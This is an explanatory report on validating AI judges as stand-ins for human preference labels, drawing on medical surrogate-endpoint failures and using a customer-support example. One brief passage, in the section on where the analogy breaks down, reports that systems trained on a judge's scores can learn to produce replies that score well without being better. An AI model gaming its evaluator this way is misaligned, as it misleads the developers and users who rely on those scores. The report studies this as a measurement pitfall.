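# When an AI Judge Can Validly Stand In for Human Preference Judgments

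## AI judges and surrogate endpoints: the background

An AI judge is a language model that reads a request and one or two responses to it, then returns either a score or a choice of the better response. Companies and researchers use these judges in place of people who would read two responses to the same request and record which one they prefer. That recorded choice is called a human preference label. The judge's output has the same form and costs far less, but it is a different measurement, and anyone who relies on it assumes that human labels would have led to the same decision.

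Medicine has relied on assumptions of this kind for decades. Researchers often evaluate a drug by its effect on a laboratory value or blood pressure, because the outcome that matters to patients takes years to appear. Statisticians have developed criteria for when this is safe. Most of these criteria can be applied to AI judges, though some must be modified first.

### What a judge does and what its labels are for

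In the scored form, which the literature calls pointwise, the judge sees one response at a time. Under a typical prompt, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge rates a response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and returns a single whole number without explanation. In the pairwise form, the judge sees two responses to the same request and answers A, B or, in some set-ups, "tie". *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) represents the pairwise judge as a function that maps an instruction i and two responses (r_m, r_n) to a choice s, either m or n. A listwise form, for longer lists of responses, matters less here.

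According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while scoring suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution. A scoring judge can also produce a pairwise verdict by scoring both responses and comparing the results.

Prompts for demanding tasks are longer. *WorkFactory* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge that compares pieces of professional work, including documents and other files. They require the judge to inspect each submission independently before comparing the two and to treat a corrupt or missing file as a real failure. They also forbid it to guess which system produced the work or to favour a submission for its position. These instructions address errors that the prompt's writers feared, but testing is needed to find out whether the judge avoids them.

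Developers use the resulting labels for two purposes, the first of which is to compare systems. AlpacaEval, a widely used early benchmark of this type, runs a model on a set of instructions and reports how often a strong judge such as GPT-4 prefers its output to that of a reference model, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. A later version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reported that this version's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) later tested 23 models and found that the correlation with Chatbot Arena had fallen since release for every benchmark of this kind it examined, probably because newer and stronger models are harder to tell apart. AlpacaEval was among the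 worst affected.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a system produces responses, a judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system towards responses that score higher. The judge may also contribute indirectly, by labelling data for a reward model, which learns to predict preferences and supplies the score during training. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gave AI models nearly the same guideline that human annotators followed, plus up to eight labelled examples, and had them label pairs of responses to help train reward models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that feedback from people or from AI remains the main training method where nobody can check an answer mechanically, as with advice or creative writing.

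### Why people substitute a judge for human labels

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge is cost. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices from professionals and valued their time at $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. Simpler labels from online workers are much cheaper, but labels from a model cost even less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of a hate speech label at 8.3 cents from a human and a tenth of a cent from GPT-5.2.

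AI judges can also save time. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI output with experts' work on professional tasks, an average comparison took an expert over an hour. Its experimental automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and a team might well accept the slightly lower agreement to save that time. In customer support, *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) found an AI judge about 15 times faster than its human annotators at checking case summaries.

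Liu and colleagues trained systems with batches of 1,024 for up to 1,200 steps, so a full run required at least 1.2 million scored responses. Human scoring would have cost about $100,000 per run at 8.3 cents a response, or about $19 million at the professionals' rate of $16. Few teams can realistically use people at that scale, so their practical choice is between a validated AI judge and an unvalidated one.

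### Surrogate and true endpoints

An endpoint is an outcome that a clinical trial measures. The true endpoint is the outcome that the decision is about. In medicine, that is whether patients feel better, function better or live longer, which the US Food and Drug Administration's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* calls the clinical outcome. A surrogate endpoint is a cheaper or faster measure that researchers use instead because they expect it to predict the true endpoint.

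The standard example of a surrogate endpoint is blood pressure, which stands in for stroke. Strokes are rare enough that a trial counting them must be large and long. One British trial of drugs for mild hypertension enrolled 17,354 people and followed them for five years on average. Blood pressure responds sooner and can be measured in every participant. Many trials of many kinds of drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) lowers the risk of stroke, so the FDA accepts lower systolic pressure as evidence of lower stroke risk. The agency relied on surrogate endpoints for 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012.

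The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* requires a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. For blood pressure to qualify as a surrogate for stroke, treatments that lower it must also prevent strokes, and the size of the drop in blood pressure should give some indication of how many strokes are prevented. An association between high blood pressure and stroke is not enough.

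Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, using 18 randomised trials. They plotted each trial as a point, with how much more blood pressure fell in the treated group than in the control group on one axis and the fraction by which treatment reduced strokes on the other. Differences in systolic pressure accounted for 41% of the variation in stroke benefit between trials, and differences in diastolic pressure (the lower number) for 64%. From the line fitted to these points, they calculated that a new drug would have to lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mmHg more than the control before one could confidently predict any benefit against stroke. They found no usable threshold for deaths from cardiovascular disease or from any cause.

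Blood pressure is about as good as surrogates get, yet much of the variation remains unexplained. Small improvements in blood pressure don't support any conclusion about the outcome, and it works as a surrogate for one outcome but fails for a related one. Other surrogates have been far less reliable and have led doctors to harm patients.

### From a clinical trial to a comparison of AI systems

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' messages. Its engineers have rewritten the assistant's instructions, and the company must decide whether to adopt the new version. It wants to know which version customers prefer, and it has an AI judge that can read thousands of replies overnight.

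*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers the question "Where is my card?" at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. The first version could only search a knowledge base or hand the customer to a person. Later versions could also track deliveries and reissue a card. AI judges checked each version for faults such as an incomplete resolution or a long-winded reply, and three analysts labelled examples by majority vote so that the team could test the judges. The team dropped versions that scored badly and tried the others on live customers, starting with 1% of traffic.

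The table matches the parts of a clinical trial to those of such a comparison. It follows *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which treats each change to an AI system as the equivalent of a clinical trial.

| Clinical trial | Comparison of AI systems | Customer-support example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Request | One customer's message |
| Treatment | Change | The rewritten instructions |
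| Treated arm and control arm | System with the change and system without it | New version and old version |
| Trial | One comparison of versions | New against old on the same 1,000 messages |
| Surrogate endpoint (blood pressure) | Judge verdict | Whether the judge prefers a reply to a baseline reply |
| True endpoint (stroke) | Human preference | Whether a customer prefers a reply to a baseline reply |
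| Collection of past trials | Record of past changes that both judge and people assessed | The assistant's earlier updates |

A thousand messages in one comparison correspond to a thousand patients in one trial. The company can learn a lot from them about this change, but very little about how far off the judge would be on the next one. Lassere and colleagues could draw their line only because they had 18 trials.

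The true endpoint has to be chosen too. Schultzberg also uses a support assistant as an example, but the outcome of interest there is whether the customer's problem stays solved, with no hand-off to a person and no new contact within seven days. A customer may like a reply and still write again the next morning. This report uses preference as the true endpoint, so showing that a judge is a valid surrogate for preference does not show that it is a valid surrogate for resolution.

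Some notation will save words. Let W stand for the arm: W = 1 for the system with the change and W = 0 for the system without it. For every request there is also a baseline reply, which stays fixed; in the example, experienced support staff wrote the baseline replies once and nobody has edited them since. S is the judge's verdict on a reply: 1 if the judge prefers it to the baseline reply, 0 if it prefers the baseline, and ½ for a tie. Y is the human verdict on the same pair, coded in the same way. A version's win rate is the average of its verdicts over all requests, and each version has two, one from the judge and one from people. Writing E for that average:

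judge effect = E[S | W = 1] − E[S | W = 0]

human effect = E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0]

In an invented example, the judge prefers the old version's reply to the baseline on 520 of 1,000 messages and the new version's on 580, so the judge effect is 58% − 52%, or +6 percentage points. Customers who read the same pairs prefer the old version's reply on 500 messages and the new version's on 530, so the human effect is +3 points. A company that pays only for the judge sees the judge effect and wants to know what it can conclude about the human effect. The judge would serve well even though the two effects differ, provided that a judge effect of +6 reliably meant a human effect of about +3. It would be dangerous if the same +6 sometimes came with a human effect of −2.

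Comparing each version with a fixed baseline gives each arm its own verdicts, so one can check whether the judge errs more on one version than on the other. A direct comparison of new with old doesn't allow this check, because it yields a single verdict per message that belongs to neither arm. A fixed baseline also keeps results comparable from one update to the next. Published evaluations do much the same. *GDPval* measures models against experts' finished work, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* anchors the ratings from its panel of judges to one frozen model. However, using a baseline loses some sensitivity. If both versions beat the baseline nearly every time, their win rates are close to 100% and a real difference between them hardly shows.

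### Three ways in which the analogy is imperfect

The drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, so blood pressure is on the causal path to the true endpoint. An AI judge's verdict is not on the causal path to a person's verdict. The change alters the reply, which the judge and the person each read, and neither verdict influences the other. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, therefore treat the judge's score and the human label as "parallel measurements of the response". A medical surrogate is supported by both a mechanism and data, but the case for a judge rests on data alone. If the new version writes more politely but gives more wrong delivery dates, and the judge's score reflects only the politeness, the wrong dates still affect the customer's verdict. The Prentice criterion, which requires that the treatment provide no further information about the true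 endpoint once the surrogate is known, still applies as a statistical condition but no longer describes a causal chain.

A trial happens once, whereas an analyst can re-run a judge at will. The same message can go to both versions, the same reply can go to the judge ten times, and a newer judge can read last year's replies. Repetition helps because a judge may answer differently each time. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out by how much. They studied AI models that stand in for the participants of an experiment, but the arithmetic applies to judges as well. Suppose a team learns from past data how the AI's output relates to the human outcome, and uses that relation to estimate a human effect. Under a simple linear model, noise in the output shrinks the estimate by the factor

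R = V / (V + σ²/K)

where V is the variance of the AI's average answer across cases (after accounting for known features of each case), σ² is the variance of the noise in a single answer, and K is the number of answers that the team averages. If V and σ² are equal, one answer per case recovers half of the true effect and ten recover 91%. In a simulation with deliberately heavy noise, where the true effect was 0.30, Persson and colleagues obtained 0.02 from single answers and 0.28 from averages of 200.

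Averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time. As Schultzberg points out, more data then give a more precise wrong answer. A judge that can be re-run can also be altered, and small alterations matter. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues used an optimisation program to rewrite a judge's prompt. Before the rewrite, two closely related models using the prompt agreed no better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement). Afterwards, their kappa was 0.745. Evidence about a judge therefore applies only to the model, prompt and sampling settings that were tested.

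Finally, a system can adapt to the judge that measures it, whereas blood vessels do not adapt to a blood pressure cuff. Liu and colleagues found that a system trained on a judge's scores can learn to write replies that score well but are no better. Selection can have a similar but milder effect. When developers keep whichever version the judge ranks highest, they select for the judge's quirks as well as for real improvement. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* found results consistent with open models having benefited in this way from the original judge's preference for longer replies. A judge may therefore predict human preference well among versions that weren't tuned to it, but badly among versions that its own verdicts helped to produce.

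## Cases where medical surrogates misled, and cases where they worked

Doctors trust blood pressure because trials of many drugs measured it and also counted strokes. The first four surrogates below were supported only by a plausible biological argument and the observation that patients with better readings tended to do better. For each one, a large trial eventually counted deaths or other serious events. The treatment improved the surrogate in all four trials, but in three of them more patients died in the group whose surrogate had improved.

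### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have extra, badly timed heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that hundreds of thousands of patients a year received drugs of this class for this reason.

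The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats in patients who had at least six an hour and few or no symptoms. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients while a portable recorder counted the beats. One of three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia, the surrogate outcome, in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo.

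After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). Arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, totalled 33 in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

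CAST enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, at least at first, yet the death rate more than doubled. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. The enrollment rule makes it hard to blame the deaths on patients whose extra beats had continued.

### Raising HDL cholesterol

LDL and HDL particles carry most of the cholesterol in the blood. LDL particles deposit it in artery walls, and people with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, while those with more HDL cholesterol have fewer. Torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others.

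Torcetrapib, a drug that blocks the protein CETP, looked promising. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) describes Japanese families whose mutations in the CETP gene gave them very high HDL and reduced LDL, and experiments in which blocking the protein protected rabbits' arteries. In early human studies, torcetrapib raised HDL by 60% to 100% and lowered LDL by up to 20%.

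The large trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart attack or stroke. All took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering statin; half also took torcetrapib and half a placebo. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), after a year HDL had risen by 34.2 mg/dl and LDL had fallen by 21.5 mg/dl with torcetrapib. With the placebo, HDL had risen by 0.5 mg/dl and LDL by 0.9 mg/dl.

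The investigators had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days. By then, 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the control group, and 1.2% had died, compared with 0.8%. The torcetrapib group had 49 cardiovascular deaths and 40 deaths from other causes, while the control group had 35 and 20.

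One explanation is that torcetrapib does harm by a route unrelated to cholesterol. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, compared with 0.9 in the other group, and it increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Nurmohamed and colleagues point out that torcetrapib had the same side effects in animals that have no CETP, so blocking CETP can't have caused them. (Their affiliations include a company that develops a newer CETP drug, which gives them a reason to blame torcetrapib rather than its target.) But the rise in blood pressure doesn't fully explain the harm. In the investigators' later analysis of the torcetrapib patients, those whose blood pressure rose more had died less often (0.9% against 1.5%).

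Another explanation is that raising HDL did not help patients. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that the side effects would have had to be implausibly large to outweigh the benefits expected from the cholesterol changes, had those benefits been real. A trial of a second CETP drug, dalcetrapib, supports this. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by roughly a third, barely changed LDL and had none of torcetrapib's hormonal effects. Among 15,871 patients, it had no measurable effect on cardiovascular events. Both explanations are probably right, and torcetrapib harmed patients through some other effect while the rise in HDL gave them no benefit.

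### Lowering blood sugar

Type 2 diabetes raises blood sugar and the risk of heart attack and stroke. Doctors track blood sugar through HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to nearly normal would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than ordinary treatment.

The trial enrolled 10,251 patients with an average age of 62, about a third of whom had already had a cardiovascular event. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% and the standard group for 7.0% to 7.9%. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that the groups reached 6.4% and 7.5%, respectively. Intensive treatment missed its target but still lowered the surrogate, HbA1c, well below the standard group's level.

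*Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that 257 patients in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group had died by the time the investigators stopped the comparison, about two years early. The main outcome (a non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke or cardiovascular death) occurred in 352 patients with intensive treatment and 371 with standard treatment, a difference that chance could easily produce.

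Nobody knows for certain what caused the excess deaths. Severe episodes of low blood sugar seemed the obvious explanation, since they affected 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that they accounted for few of the deaths. A review on MDedge adds that no particular drug clearly explained the excess either.

In a similar trial, ADVANCE, the intensive group also reached an HbA1c of 6.4% but had slightly fewer deaths than the control group, a difference within the range of chance. ADVANCE's patients had started from a lower level (a median of 7.2%, against 8.1% in ACCORD), and only 2.7% of the intensive group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Since the same surrogate value went with excess deaths in only one of the two trials, it seems to matter who the patients are and how doctors lower their HbA1c.

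### Delaying tumour growth

Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, which is the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. One would expect a drug that slows a fatal tumour to help the patient live longer.

In E2100, a trial in advanced breast cancer, median progression-free survival was 5.9 months with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel alone and 11.8 months with bevacizumab added. *Paclitaxel plus bevacizumab versus paclitaxel alone for metastatic breast cancer* (2007) reports median overall survival of 25.2 months without bevacizumab and 26.7 months with it, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.16). Bevacizumab clearly increased side effects. Severe high blood pressure occurred in 14.8% of patients who received it and in none of those on paclitaxel alone, and infections occurred in 9.3% and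 2.9%, respectively.

Supporters of such drugs often argue that trials miss a survival benefit because patients in the control group receive the drug later, once their tumours have grown. That may have happened in AVADO, a subsequent trial in which 40% of patients received bevacizumab as a later treatment. But the argument is a weak defence of E2100, because *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer* notes that E2100 also found no survival benefit, even though it did not allow patients to cross over to the drug.

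The gain on the surrogate was also smaller in other trials. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* lists gains of 1.9 months in AVADO and of 1.2 and 2.9 months in two parts of another trial, each with different chemotherapy. When a further trial repeated E2100's combination, the figures were 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 without it. The gain was smaller mainly because the control group did much better than E2100's had. The oncologist Sudeep Gupta (2010) recounts in *Progression-free or overall… That is the question…* that E2100 stopped early, after 65% of the planned events. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate the benefit.

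The FDA had provisionally approved this use in 2008 based on E2100. Its advisers later voted 12 to 1 against the drug. By 2011, according to *A randomized phase III double-blind placebo-controlled trial of first line chemotherapy*, the agency had withdrawn the approval because of toxicity concerns and the lack of a survival benefit. Unlike the drugs in CAST, bevacizumab did not measurably shorten lives in E2100, but patients endured its side effects for a benefit that appeared on scans without longer survival.

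### Surrogates that held up

The causal argument for using HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, as a surrogate is simple. The virus causes the disease, so a drug that removes the virus should prevent the disease. Even so, the biostatistician Thomas Fleming was cautious in a talk that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). He judged that keeping the virus undetectable for a year was "probably" a reliable surrogate for preventing AIDS-related illness and death. He limited this judgment to patients with CD4 counts below 150, which indicate advanced disease because HIV destroys CD4 immune cells.

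A measure can predict an outcome and still fail as a surrogate for it. Pregnant women with HIV are much less likely to infect their babies if their CD4 count is high. But Fleming reported that raising the count late in pregnancy with interleukin-2, which stimulates the immune system, has no effect on transmission, because the count is not part of what causes it. The count presumably predicts transmission only because women with more virus tend to have fewer CD4 cells.

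LDL cholesterol has more varied support as a surrogate. Statins block an enzyme needed to make cholesterol, ezetimibe prevents the gut from absorbing it, and PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver clear it from the blood. Nurmohamed and colleagues estimate that treatment reduces cardiovascular risk by about 22% for every 1 mmol/L (38.67 mg/dl) that it lowers LDL. They also cite genetic evidence from 102,837 people, which researchers then checked in another 189,539. Some people inherit variants that mimic one of these drugs. The same difference in LDL went with the same difference in risk, whichever gene was involved.

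Anacetrapib, a CETP drug that lowers LDL without torcetrapib's side effects, reduced major coronary events from 11.8% to 10.8% over about four years in a trial of 30,449 patients. That is roughly the reduction its effect on LDL and similar particles would predict.

*Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) described blood pressure as a well-accepted surrogate for heart attacks and strokes. Outcome trials already supported its use by then.

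For these surrogates, unlike those in the four failures, researchers had repeatedly changed the surrogate by treatment and counted the outcome. For LDL and blood pressure, they had done so with drugs that work in different ways. The evidence for the failed surrogates came mainly from comparisons between patients. Patients with better readings may do better because they were healthier to begin with, so a drug that improves the reading may not make anyone healthier.

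Fleming described a trial in which a surrogate's correlation with survival wrongly predicted the treatment's effect. The trial compared two doses of a drug that raises haematocrit (the share of the blood that red cells make up) in patients with kidney failure, who are often anaemic. Within each group, the risk of death was 30% lower for every 10 points of additional haematocrit. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, yet the death rate was 30% higher, when the correlation would have predicted at least 25% fewer deaths. Fleming thinks blood clots were part of the cause.

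Tumour measures can also predict survival well in some settings. Fleming described an analysis of 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer, in which treatments that reduced or delayed recurrence improved survival in proportion. But recurrence in these patients comes so soon before death that measuring it saves little time, and Fleming remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Tumour measures predict survival much less well for checkpoint inhibitors, which set the immune system against tumours. DeMets and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 trials in which effects on progression-free survival correlated at only 0.42 with effects on overall survival.

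Even evidence from many kinds of drugs does not guarantee that a surrogate will work for the next one. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.58 mmol/L relative to the control group. At a 22% reduction in cardiovascular events per mmol/L, that predicts roughly 13% fewer events, even if the rise in HDL was worthless, but the trial found 25% more. Niacin, an older drug, also lowers LDL, and *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports that recent trials found no fewer cardiovascular events or deaths when patients added it to a statin. Fleming, who calls the step from tested drugs to a new one "bridging", agreed that evidence from many kinds of treatment would strengthen a surrogate, but pointed out that lipids had seemed to have such evidence until torcetrapib. DeMets and colleagues therefore hold that doctors can rely on a validated surrogate only for the drugs or drug classes used to validate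 it.

### How surrogates fail

Fleming and David DeMets explained such failures in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996) by drawing the causal paths between disease, treatment, surrogate and outcome. The paper became a standard reference.

In the simplest case, something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, but the surrogate does not affect the outcome. The two move together among untreated patients, but changing the surrogate with a treatment does not change the outcome. Fleming's example is the CD4 count in mother-to-child transmission of HIV. HDL cholesterol is very likely another, given the dalcetrapib result and genetic studies in which variants that change HDL alone show no association with heart disease.

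A surrogate can also lie on only one of several paths to the outcome. If the treatment acts only on that path, the surrogate exaggerates the benefit. Bevacizumab arguably fits this pattern best. In E2100, patients on paclitaxel alone had a median progression-free survival of 5.9 months and a median overall survival of 25.2 months. Much of their remaining life therefore came after progression, when later treatments and the further course of the disease determined how long they lived. A drug that delays the first progression may do nothing for that longer period. The lack of a clear reduction in cardiovascular events in ACCORD may have a similar explanation, because blood sugar is only one of several causes of heart attacks.

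The deaths in ACCORD, CAST and ILLUMINATE need a different explanation. In these trials, the treatment seems to have affected the outcome in ways the surrogate did not capture. Fleming attributes the CAST result to this mechanism, since the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but killed patients through some other action. The evidence is reasonably good for torcetrapib, the drug in ILLUMINATE, because its hormonal side effects appear in animals without CETP, although nobody has traced the deaths to any one of those effects. ACCORD is the least certain case, because its investigators found extra harms but could not connect them to most of the excess deaths. This mechanism is the most dangerous because the harm can exceed any good the treatment does through the surrogate.

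The same diagrams also allow for the opposite error, because a treatment can help by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers considered judging a treatment, gamma-interferon, by whether it increased bacterial killing, but decided to count infections as well. The treatment reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so they would have rejected it if they had relied on the surrogate.

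A change to an AI system affects people's preferences by altering some qualities of its replies, such as accuracy, tone or length. An AI judge may weigh these qualities differently than people do.

| How the surrogate fails | Medical case | Question to ask of an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| It is not on the path to the outcome | HDL cholesterol; CD4 count in mother-to-child transmission | Does the judge respond to the qualities that make people prefer a reply, or to features that usually accompany them? |
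| The treatment works through only one of several paths | Bevacizumab | How much do the qualities that the change improves matter to people, compared with those it leaves alone? |
| The treatment has effects of its own that the surrogate does not register | CAST; torcetrapib; probably ACCORD | What else does the change do to the replies that people would notice and the judge would miss? |
| The treatment helps by a path that bypasses the surrogate | Gamma-interferon | Could a change make people prefer the replies without raising the judge's score? |

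## Decide whose preference the judge replaces, and for which decision

Calling an AI judge "valid" means little without naming the people whose preferences it replaces and the decision its verdicts will inform. The evidence a team needs depends on both, so reporting only that "our judge agrees with people" leaves out necessary information. Similarly, blood pressure is a usable surrogate for stroke but not for death from any cause.

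### Write down the claim

Schultzberg separates four claims that teams tend to treat as one. The table restates them for preference judges and adds a fifth for judges that supply training labels.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A decision that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs: the judge's verdict on a reply matches the human verdict | Judge and human labels on the same replies | Holding back one doubtful reply for a person to check |
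| Rankings of systems: the judge puts systems in the order people would | A judge ranking and a human ranking of the same systems | Shortlisting suppliers' models |
| Units within one trial: once the judge's verdict is known, the arm tells nothing more about the human verdict (the Prentice criterion) | Judge and human verdicts on the same replies, from both arms | Estimating the effect of one change when people have labelled only some of the messages |
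| Effects of changes: judge effects predict human effects | Many past changes, each with both effects | Adopting a new version without asking people |
| Training labels: a system trained on the judge's labels is one that people prefer | Human comparisons of the trained system with alternatives | Replacing annotators in training |

Most validation work supports the first or second claim, but a decision to adopt a new version requires the fourth. Schultzberg also proves that the third and fourth are independent. The Prentice criterion can hold perfectly in every past comparison while judge effects give no information about human effects, for instance because the relation between the two verdicts differs from one change to the next.

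The third claim is hard to test in Schultzberg's setting because the judge scores replies, while the outcome is what users do later. This problem doesn't arise when the true endpoint is preference, because the judge and the person can read the same reply.

Training needs a claim of its own because a system can adapt to the judge that labels its replies.

The company with the customer-support assistant wants to make the fourth claim. A first draft might read: "When we rewrite the assistant's instructions, if the judge prefers the new version by a large enough margin, humans prefer it too." This draft doesn't yet specify which humans.

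### Choose the people

Users are the obvious authority on what they prefer, but a single vote is a noisy record of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

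Users' opinions also depend on what they have heard about a system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each saw a web page about one of six models and then used that model for three tasks. The page described the model accurately, as a stronger one or as a weaker one. The description still affected people's ratings of the model after the tasks, though it made no difference to the quality of the work they produced with it, as scored by an AI judge. People rated the model's usefulness and intelligence rather than choosing between two replies. A comparison that hides which version wrote which reply should avoid most of the problem.

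Paid annotators are easier to recruit and instruct, but they often have to guess what somebody else would like. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each pair of dialogues and judged which one the user would find more satisfying. They agreed 47.4% of the time, or 65.1% excluding ties. Annotators for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found it hard to assess coding answers for a user whose technical preferences they did not share or fully understand.

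*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) could check guesses about writers' emotions because the people who wrote the posts also labelled their own emotions. Neither human outsiders nor AI models matched the writers' labels well (Cohen's kappas ranged from 0 to 0.45), but the models did better than the outsiders on most emotions. A validation that treated the outsiders' labels as correct would have counted some of the models' better answers as errors. Similarly, Nubank's judges stood in for three analysts, who themselves stood in for customers. Comparing the judges with the analysts tests only the first substitution.

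Experts can catch faults that users miss, such as a wrong statement about the law, but they do not all apply the same standard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), specialists agreed with one another on 93% of the texts that AI models labelled alike, but on only 60% of those the models labelled differently. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had a small open model predict the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. Before any adaptation, it matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's 2%.

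When the model was then adapted to each expert, adding the expert's written criteria to a description of their background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may partly be rationalisations. Either way, a judge prompt that copies an expert's stated rules may not reproduce the expert's scores.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the choice of people matters, using a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate is probably higher across the whole dataset, because unanimous pairs are easier and the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

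The six-model ranking was partly lucky. Switching from one group to the other moved the gap between two models' win rates with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Jha calculates that on a leaderboard of ten models, the switch would change at least one position with probability 0.86. In the invented support example the human effect is only +3 points, so the choice between experts and customers could decide whether the new version seems worth adopting. (Two versions of one assistant are more alike than two unrelated models, so the shift may well be smaller.)

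Jha's three AI judges also agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. A judge's measured "agreement with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the researchers hired.

A claim about customers' preferences should be checked against the preferences of customers who don't know which version wrote each reply. Annotators can replace customers if somebody has checked the annotators' preferences against those of customers. Experts' labels are better used separately to assess faults that customers cannot see, because averaging them with customers' labels would produce a number that describes neither group.

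### How noisy votes limit agreement

Suppose that most customers prefer one reply in each pair, and that a single vote goes to that reply with probability q, independently of other votes. Two votes then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

A perfect judge, which always picks the reply most customers prefer, agrees with a single vote only with probability q. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people compare arguments for persuasiveness, and two people agreed 56% of the time. Under this simple model, that makes q about 0.67, so a perfect judge would be marked wrong on about a third of single votes. It would match the majority of three voters 75% of the time and the majority of five 80% of the time.

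The actual judge in that experiment matched the human majority 72% of the time. The 56% figure measures agreement with another individual's vote, which is noisier than a majority, so anyone's agreement with the majority tends to be higher. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives the same warning about comparing judges with an average of two experts.

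A fairer test removes one person from the panel and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the rest. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* did at least as well as the removed person in 84.1% of such comparisons. Results were much less favourable for AI models that check pairs of test sentences. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) rates these models by the largest human panel whose accuracy they match. None matched a panel of three, and on one of the two benchmarks six of the seven were less accurate than a single person.

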